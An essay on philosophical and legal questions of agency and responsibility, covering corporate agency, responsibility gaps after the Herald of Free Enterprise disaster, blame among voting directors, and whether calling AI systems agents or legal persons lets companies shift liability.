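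The usual economic theory of the firm describes a firm as maximising its expected profit given what it believes about the market. List cites this as an example of economists treating firms as agents. Jensen and Meckling object that the theory treats the firm as a black box and doesn't explain how people with conflicting aims end up maximising its profit. Both points can be right. Assuming that firms seek profit may be enough to predict how they will respond to a tax on steel, but predicting when managers will pass up a profit requires knowing about contracts and incentives.

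Jensen and Meckling assume that everyone connected with the firm tries to get as much as possible of what they want, so they take the intentional stance towards managers and shareholders instead of towards the firm. One could ask why the analysis should stop at individuals, since a manager is also made of parts.

List defends group agency by comparing a group's members to the parts of a person's body. A person's muscles and visual cortex contribute to what she does, but she is the one who acts. An obvious objection is that managers have goals of their own and muscles don't. List answers that even if another agent took over the work of one part of her brain, she would still be the one acting. This shows that an agent could have other agents as parts, but it doesn't show that a company is such an agent, because the parts of a company can pursue aims that conflict with any aim we ascribe to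 the whole.

Another difficulty for the contract view is that a contract needs parties. When a supplier sells steel to the company, the agreement is with the company and remains in force even if every director resigns. Jensen and Meckling can reply that the legal fiction exists for this purpose. But they also think it makes little sense to distinguish what is inside a firm from what is outside it. If so, nobody could say where the supposed agent ends unless an observer chose a boundary for it.

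### Is it enough that the description works?

List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He says we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting these conditions, so it isn't surprising that a company meets them too.

Critics object that List and Pettit's criteria depend too much on interpretation. A sales forecast is the company's belief only if someone interprets it that way. And if being an agent just means that observers can best explain a thing by treating it as one, companies could stop being agents because an economist published a better theory of contracts.

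In his work on free will, List concedes that many people will find Dennett's criterion "too interpretivist". He treats the success of the intentional stance only as evidence of agency, and he defends group agency in the same way. He argues that social scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents, so we have reason to think they are agents, though other evidence could change our minds.

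This means we could be wrong about whether a company is an agent. But Jensen and Meckling deny that social scientists need to treat firms as agents, so the argument won't persuade anyone who shares their view. We could make the disagreement more precise by asking whether knowing the company's goal improves our predictions when we already know its contracts, votes and routines. Knowing the goal may add little to a prediction about next month, when existing contracts settle most of what will happen. It probably adds more when something happens that no contract or rule covers, such as a sudden steel shortage.

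We could also look inside the company for something that plays the role of a desire. Suppose the board sets a profit target, and managers consult it before they approve any spending. Even if they don't care about the target, it affects what they order and whom they hire, and their decisions would change if the board changed it. The target is then a state of the company that helps cause its actions, and it is easier to find than the corresponding state in a person's brain. A target that the board printed in its annual report but nobody consulted would not be a desire in this sense.

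### What people think a company can feel

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz studied which mental states people ascribe to companies by asking them about sentences that described a company in psychological terms. People were willing to say that a company intends or wants something, but not that it feels joy or pain. Knobe discusses the study in Scientific American.

Knobe adds that researchers later compared the mental states people ascribe to Google and to God, and found exactly the same pattern. People treated both as capable of a wide range of psychological states but not of truly feeling anything. He notes that nobody had proposed a theory to explain this.

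Knobe and Prinz also found that people would accept that a company was upset, but not that it was feeling upset. This suggested that people separate conscious experience from other mental states. However, the sentences in the study also differed in other ways, and the effect disappeared when other researchers corrected this. For example, people found "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed" about equally acceptable.

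It is unclear whether people refuse to say that a company feels pain because they think it isn't conscious or because it has no body to injure. People may also accept a sentence about feelings without taking it literally, as when investors say that the market is nervous but don't believe that it feels anything.

In "The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off" (2012), the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young found that the more mind people attributed to a group, the less they attributed to its individual members. People also judged the groups they saw as having more mind to be more cohesive and more responsible for what they did together. The trade-off isn't logically necessary, since a company and all its directors could have goals at the same time. But if people tend to see less mind in the members when they see more in the group, describing a closure as the company's decision may make them think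 less about the directors who voted for it.

### Who is responsible for a disaster?

In 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, killing almost two hundred people. According to List, who takes the example from Pettit, an inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards. But the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, and it did not treat the company as capable of bearing responsibility. List calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap.

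It is tempting to infer that the company must have been responsible, because otherwise nobody was. List warns against this. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when an unforeseeable crowd of pedestrians causes a stampede although no one has done anything wrong. He thinks a company can be responsible only if it meets three conditions:

- **Moral agency:** it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them.
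- **Information:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge its choices.
- **Control:** it can choose between alternatives, and its own attitudes make the difference to what it does.

A ferry company could meet the moral agency condition by having a safety committee that can forbid a ship to sail. List suggests that governments license powerful organisations only if they have such procedures. By that standard, a company without them should not have been running ferries.

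Individuals can also be responsible for the parts they played, but a general rule for dividing the blame is hard to find. Suppose seven directors vote five to two to cut safety inspections. None of the five changed the result alone, because the motion would still have passed four to three if any one of them had voted against it. One could instead blame anyone whose vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to pass the motion. Any four of the five votes in favour were enough, and each of the five directors belongs to such a set, so all five would share the blame.

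This rule works for the directors, but it is harder to apply to the court, where each judge supported two of the premises but none supported the verdict that the defendant was liable. If the verdict was unjust, we might blame the judges for using that procedure or for a mistaken view about one of the premises, but we can't blame any of them for wanting the defendant to lose.

Having duties doesn't give a company the same rights as a person. List thinks that a thing can matter for its own sake only if it has at least the potential for conscious experience, and that companies lack the dense internal feedback that neuroscientists associate with consciousness in brains. Companies can still have rights, such as the right to own property, if those rights serve people's interests. By this standard, someone arguing that companies should have free speech would have to show that it benefits society,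 not just that companies count as persons under the law.

### Can calling an AI model an agent move the blame?

List holds that some agents, including many animals, are not responsible for anything. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject this separation of agency from responsibility. They argue that agency is a status that arises when people treat something as answerable for what it does, rather than a property an individual has. The same system could therefore be an agent in one social setting and not in another.

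Their account draws on work in linguistic anthropology by Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability includes being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties to act and to give reasons.

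Timaite and Castelle used these dimensions to compare six influential definitions from AI and robotics research in the 1990s. All six required an agent to control its behaviour and direct it towards some end. Only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability, namely an obligation to other agents.

If a bank's AI model loses a customer's savings and the bank says the agent made a bad decision, the customer may blame an opaque neural network instead of the people who built it, sold it or put it in charge of her money. Timaite and Castelle warn that giving AI systems legal personhood could lead to "agency washing", in which companies use that status to avoid liability.

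This is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it doesn't require us to define agency by accountability. A dog that chases a cyclist has a goal, but its owner may still have to pay for the damaged bicycle. Similarly, the bank could owe the customer her savings even if the best explanation of the loss was that the model had pursued the wrong goal. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite legal scholarship arguing that existing rules of vicarious liability, which can make one party answer for another's acts, still apply to AI agents that have no money of their own.

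Their definition is also hard to reconcile with their warning. If a thing becomes an agent when people treat it as answerable, then a company that persuaded everyone to blame its model would have made the model an agent, and it would be hard to call this a misuse of the word. They could reply that public opinion is not enough and that institutions have to grant the status properly. Their example is California, which has both given and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate. But a regulator who grants permission decides what a car may do and who will pay for accidents, which is a separate question from whether we can predict the car's route by supposing that it has a destination.

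It is also unclear how easily the blame moves. Timaite and Castelle cite experiments by Stuart and Kneer suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people are more likely to look for a human to hold accountable. This would make the bank's excuse less effective, although people might find it harder to identify the right person when hundreds worked on the model.

According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, List would prevent responsibility gaps of this kind by permitting autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed to take on its liability. The article objects that requiring moral AI demands too much, because building it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability plausibly fills the gap only if we have independent grounds for holding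 a group responsible. If a company signs the agreement, the solution depends on whether a company can be responsible for anything.

### Legal persons without goals

Legal personhood is different from both agency and responsibility. A company that exists only on paper, with no staff or plans, can own a building and be a party to a lawsuit. It is a legal person, but it has no behaviour that a goal could explain. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, and human guardians act on its behalf. A criminal gang can plan a robbery and change the plan when the police arrive, but the law doesn't recognise the gang as a person.

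Legal personhood also needn't be all or nothing. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) applies what it calls the bundle theory to AI systems, without taking a side on whether they should be legal persons. In this theory, personhood is a bundle of separate legal positions, such as being able to own property, make contracts and sue. A legislature could therefore let an AI system hold a fund to compensate people the system harms, without letting it sue or own a house. Legislators could judge this arrangement without settling whether the system wants anything, but they would need to know whether the fund would be large enough and whether the system's makers would use it to avoid paying more.
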